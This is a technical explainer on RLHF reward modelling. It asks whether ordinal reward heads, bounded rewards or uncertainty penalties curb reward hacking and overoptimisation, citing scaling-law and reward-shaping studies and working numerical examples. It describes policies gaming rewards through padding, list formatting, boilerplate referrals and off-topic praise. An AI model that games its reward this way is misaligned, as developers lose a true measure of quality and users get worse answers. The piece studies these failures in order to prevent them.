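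The choice of algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, REINFORCE scored 26 points higher than PPO on Arena Hard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how each algorithm estimates the expected reward for a prompt. PPO trains a second network to predict it, which can introduce bias, while REINFORCE uses the average reward of the other sampled responses. REINFORCE also produced longer responses, but it still led on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. A difference this large could easily mask a gain from a new reward head, so a test of ordinal rewards would need to keep the algorithm fixed.

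The team also ran PPO with an older regression reward model, and the policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, compared with 58.6 for the policy trained with the newer Bradley-Terry model. This gap doesn't show that Bradley-Terry rewards suit policies better, because the two runs differed in other ways. The older reward model started from a different version of Llama, was trained on ratings alone and scored 88.8 on RewardBench, compared with 94.1 for the newer one. Its policy also had one round of PPO instead of two, because a second round didn't help.

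## Does an ordinal head reduce reward hacking?

An ordinal head gives little protection against reward hacking by itself. Using the expected grade as the reward should help in some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the expected grade can't rise above the top of the scale. But a developer can get much the same effect by applying a logistic function to a Bradley-Terry reward, and the published experiments used that method. Once a policy is optimized for high scores, there is also only weak support for the claims that ordinal heads make fewer confident mistakes and that their grade probabilities can express uncertainty.

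### How the true reward rises and then falls

Overoptimisation happens when further training a policy against a reward model raises the measured reward but lowers the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

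The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is not the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. A KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

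Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%.

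They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ (standard deviation of true reward) × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data extends the useful range of K by only about 2.3.

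The proof depends on how many responses the annotators compared, not on what the labels contain, so the same limit applies to graded comparisons. Grades could bring a reward model closer to the limit, but they can't raise it. Real reward models can generalise from one response to similar ones, which the simplified model rules out, so grades might help more in practice.

### What a bounded reward changes

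In the five-grade example, raising a response's score from 6 to 12 adds 6 to the raw reward but only 0.04 to the expected grade. A policy trained on the expected grade therefore gains almost nothing by producing extreme scores. Training on the raw score, as with most reward models, removes this protection. The threshold penalty keeps scores small on the training data, but it doesn't limit the scores of responses the policy produces later.

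The bound doesn't affect best-of-n selection or prevent mistakes inside the normal range. If a trick raises a poor response's score from 0.8 to 5, the expected grade rises from 3.33 to 4.90, which is most of the gain available.

With a small KL penalty β, even the bounded reward gives the policy some incentive to seek extreme scores. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would still multiply the odds of the response scoring 12 over the one scoring 6 by about 44, compared with e⁶⁰⁰ for the raw score. In practice, the flatter reward probably helps mainly by making the policy change more slowly.

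### Experiments with transformed rewards

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* gives an example of why raw Bradley-Terry rewards can lead to overoptimisation. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. Training on the logarithm of the win probability multiplies those odds by only 1.01.

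The study trained policies with PPO on the raw and transformed rewards, using many KL penalties. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Policies trained on it also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional, two shortcuts that raised the reward. Because the comparison is at equal KL divergence, the improvement can't come just from moving the policy less.

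Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared more transformations. Their own method, Preference as Reward, uses σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy for one pass through about 33,000 examples, and a language model judged its responses against those of the starting policy. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

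| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped near the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Centred sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

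The policy trained on the raw reward collapsed. When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, a policy from another raw-reward run praised the beaches at length and gave no prices.

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed too. A likely reason is that its limits sit one standard deviation either side of a running average, so they rise with the policy's rewards. Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards seen so far worked almost as well as the sigmoid, though it doesn't flatten near the top. It shrinks the rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Standardised rewards are also small, yet they failed, so scale isn't the whole explanation, but it makes the benefit of the sigmoid's shape harder to judge. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rate fell with rescaling but held up with the sigmoid.

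In other experiments, Fu and colleagues tracked the proxy reward and the win rate during training. With A2C, which like PPO trains a second network (a critic) to predict rewards, the raw reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. Training then collapsed, and the win rate ended at 0.40, compared with about 0.74 for the sigmoid. The differences were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate ended at 0.52 with the raw reward and 0.62 with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B, it ended slightly higher with the raw reward (0.84) than with the sigmoid (0.81).

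Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps mainly by keeping the critic stable. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, which largely undoes the sigmoid's flattening, could also explain the weaker effect. Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid barely improved a run's best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

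These results carry over most directly to a head trained on graded comparisons. The centred sigmoid is the predicted probability of beating a reference response, which equals the expected grade when the only grades are lose (0) and win (1). With seven grades, the expected grade is still bounded, and if the thresholds are symmetric, as in the earlier example, it is still steepest when the two responses are equally good. But it flattens more slowly. At a reward difference of 4, it is about 6% of its range below its maximum, compared with 2% for the sigmoid. No experiment has tested whether learned thresholds make the curve flatten at a better point than a plain sigmoid does.

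The results are harder to apply to a head trained on ratings because it has no reference response. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid without a reference did much worse. A rating head might do better than that sigmoid, because its thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt.

The reward model's predicted win probability matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but above that, higher predictions no longer reliably meant better responses. The same caution probably applies to any head, so an ordinal head that predicts a top grade with near certainty could be just as unreliable on a policy's outputs.

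### Fewer confident mistakes on a benchmark

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that their ordinal head suits reinforcement learning because its ranking errors on RewardBench are small. Even if the smaller errors were not just a matter of scale, we could infer little from them about a trained policy, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, and benchmark responses aren't selected that way.

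For example, suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In a random sample of responses, the average error is zero. If the developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its quality is on average 2.29 above the mean, but its error also averages 2.29. Only about 1% of randomly sampled responses have an error that large.

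In this example, half of the apparent gain is real, so more selection never makes the response worse. Gao and colleagues point out that a falling gold reward therefore requires some other kind of error. For example, the policy may reach responses unlike any that annotators have seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly notes that accurate predictions on the training distribution don't guarantee accuracy on the responses that optimisation produces.

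Strength grades might still help if training on them gave the network a better measure of quality. But they limit the reward gap only for graded pairs. If the network has learned that confident language earns a higher grade, the ordinal loss doesn't stop it from giving an even higher score to language more confident than any in the training data.

Benchmark results are also a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores were useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling but not sufficient for PPO. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on that benchmark correlated negatively with policy improvement, and accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set was much more informative. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that benchmark responses may differ from those the current policy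 writes.

Average rewards can also hide reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses differences among the highest-scoring responses, which affect the policy most, so it compares the full reward distributions every 300 steps during training. A similar comparison for an ordinal head would be more informative about reward hacking than its error margins on RewardBench.

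### Can the grade probabilities penalise uncertainty?

Another way to reduce hacking is to lower the reward when the reward model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward for a model that predicts a distribution of rewards r instead of one number:

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the distribution is normal, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. An ordinal head predicts a distribution over grades, so a developer could put its mean and variance into this formula. The table does this for the five-grade example, with β = 1.

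| Score | Expected grade | Variance | Expected grade minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.33 | 1.19 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 0.34 | 4.59 |
| 6 | 4.96 | 0.06 | 4.93 |
| 12 | 5.00 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |

The penalty is largest for ordinary responses and almost disappears for extreme ones. It widens the reward gap between scores of 0.8 and 6 from 1.63 to 2.19, which increases the policy's incentive to produce high-scoring responses. With β at 0.1, the simpler formula fails. It gives a response scoring 0.8 a reward of −2.6, which is below the lowest possible grade and below the 0.6 it gives a terrible response scoring −5.

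The exact formula avoids that reversal, but it can't detect a response that exploits the network either. In an ordered logit, a higher score always means stochastically higher grades, so the pessimistic reward always rises with the score. For any β, a response that gets a high score by exploiting the network still outranks an honest response with a lower score.

The grade probabilities describe how much annotators would disagree about a response with a given score, not how likely the score is to be wrong. Hahami and colleagues say that the penalty is useful only if the variance reflects what the model doesn't know. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests using the variance of its predicted ratings to measure confidence. That variance doesn't depend on a single latent score, but it could still be small for a strange response that the model has badly misjudged.

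Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a network with separate outputs for the mean and the spread of the reward. They found that the spread alone was a poor measure of uncertainty, so they used the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses. This measure was higher for legal, Chinese and Japanese text than for the kind of chat the model had trained on. During reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward, the win rate peaked around step 600 and then fell. With the uncertainty penalty, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

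The overlap measure also has a weakness similar to that of the ordinal variance. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, two with equal means overlap completely, but two whose means differ by 4 have an overlap of only 0.14. A response with an unusually high reward therefore gets a small penalty until the policy's other responses get similarly high rewards.

A developer can avoid this by measuring uncertainty from something other than the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features lie far from those of the policy's responses before reinforcement learning. A developer can also measure the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models, which can be wide even when all the scores are high. Both methods work with a Bradley-Terry head, so they aren't a reason to choose an ordinal one.

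### Padding a response to the top grade

A violation of proportional odds can create a new way to hack the reward. Suppose annotators grade responses as poor, acceptable or excellent. Padding makes a response look more thorough, so every 100 words of it triples the odds that the response is graded at least acceptable, but the chance of "excellent" stays at 10%. Half the training responses have no padding and half have 100 words of it.

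| | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding, actual grades | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| No padding, ordered logit | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| 100 words, actual grades | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 100 words, ordered logit | 28% | 59% | 14% |

The ordered logit has one slope for both thresholds, and its best fit adds 0.86 to the score, which multiplies the odds at each threshold by 2.4. The errors look harmless on the training data, but a policy can add far more than 100 words. The next table assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate. It compares the ordered logit with a head that has a separate slope for each threshold and with scalar regression on the grades, numbered 1, 2 and 3.

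| Padding (words) | P(excellent), ordered logit | P(excellent), separate slopes | Expected grade, ordered logit | Expected grade, separate slopes | Scalar regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 10% | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 14% | 10% | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 300 | 47% | 10% | 2.40 | 2.06 | 2.35 |
| 500 | 83% | 10% | 2.82 | 2.10 | 2.85 |

With 500 words of padding, the ordered logit predicts "excellent" 83% of the time, while annotators would choose it only 10% of the time. Optimizing this reward also does little to improve the answers. Suppose annotators would grade a concise answer "excellent" 40% of the time and "acceptable" 50% of the time, for an average grade of 2.30. The ordered logit ranks it below the answer with 300 words of padding, whose true average is only 2.06. The ordered logit is no better here than scalar regression, which overrates padding by about the same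 amount.

The shared slope and extrapolation beyond the training data both contribute to the 83%. If the training data had included a few responses with 500 words of padding, a flexible network could have learned a suitable score for them. The ordered logit would then predict "excellent" about 24% of the time, which is still too high because of the shared slope. The rest of the error comes from extrapolation, which does seem to happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods such as DPO, found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

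Separate slopes fix the first problem but not the second. If padding stopped helping after 100 words, the true average grade would stay at 1.85, but the head with separate slopes would still predict 2.10 at 500 words. That error is about a quarter of the ordered logit's, because with separate slopes padding can raise a response only to "acceptable".

The separate slope at the top threshold is also harder to estimate, since few responses are excellent. With 1,000 graded responses of each length, its standard error is about 0.15. If the estimate is too high by that amount, 500 words of padding raise the predicted chance of "excellent" from 10% to 19%, and training again rewards padding.
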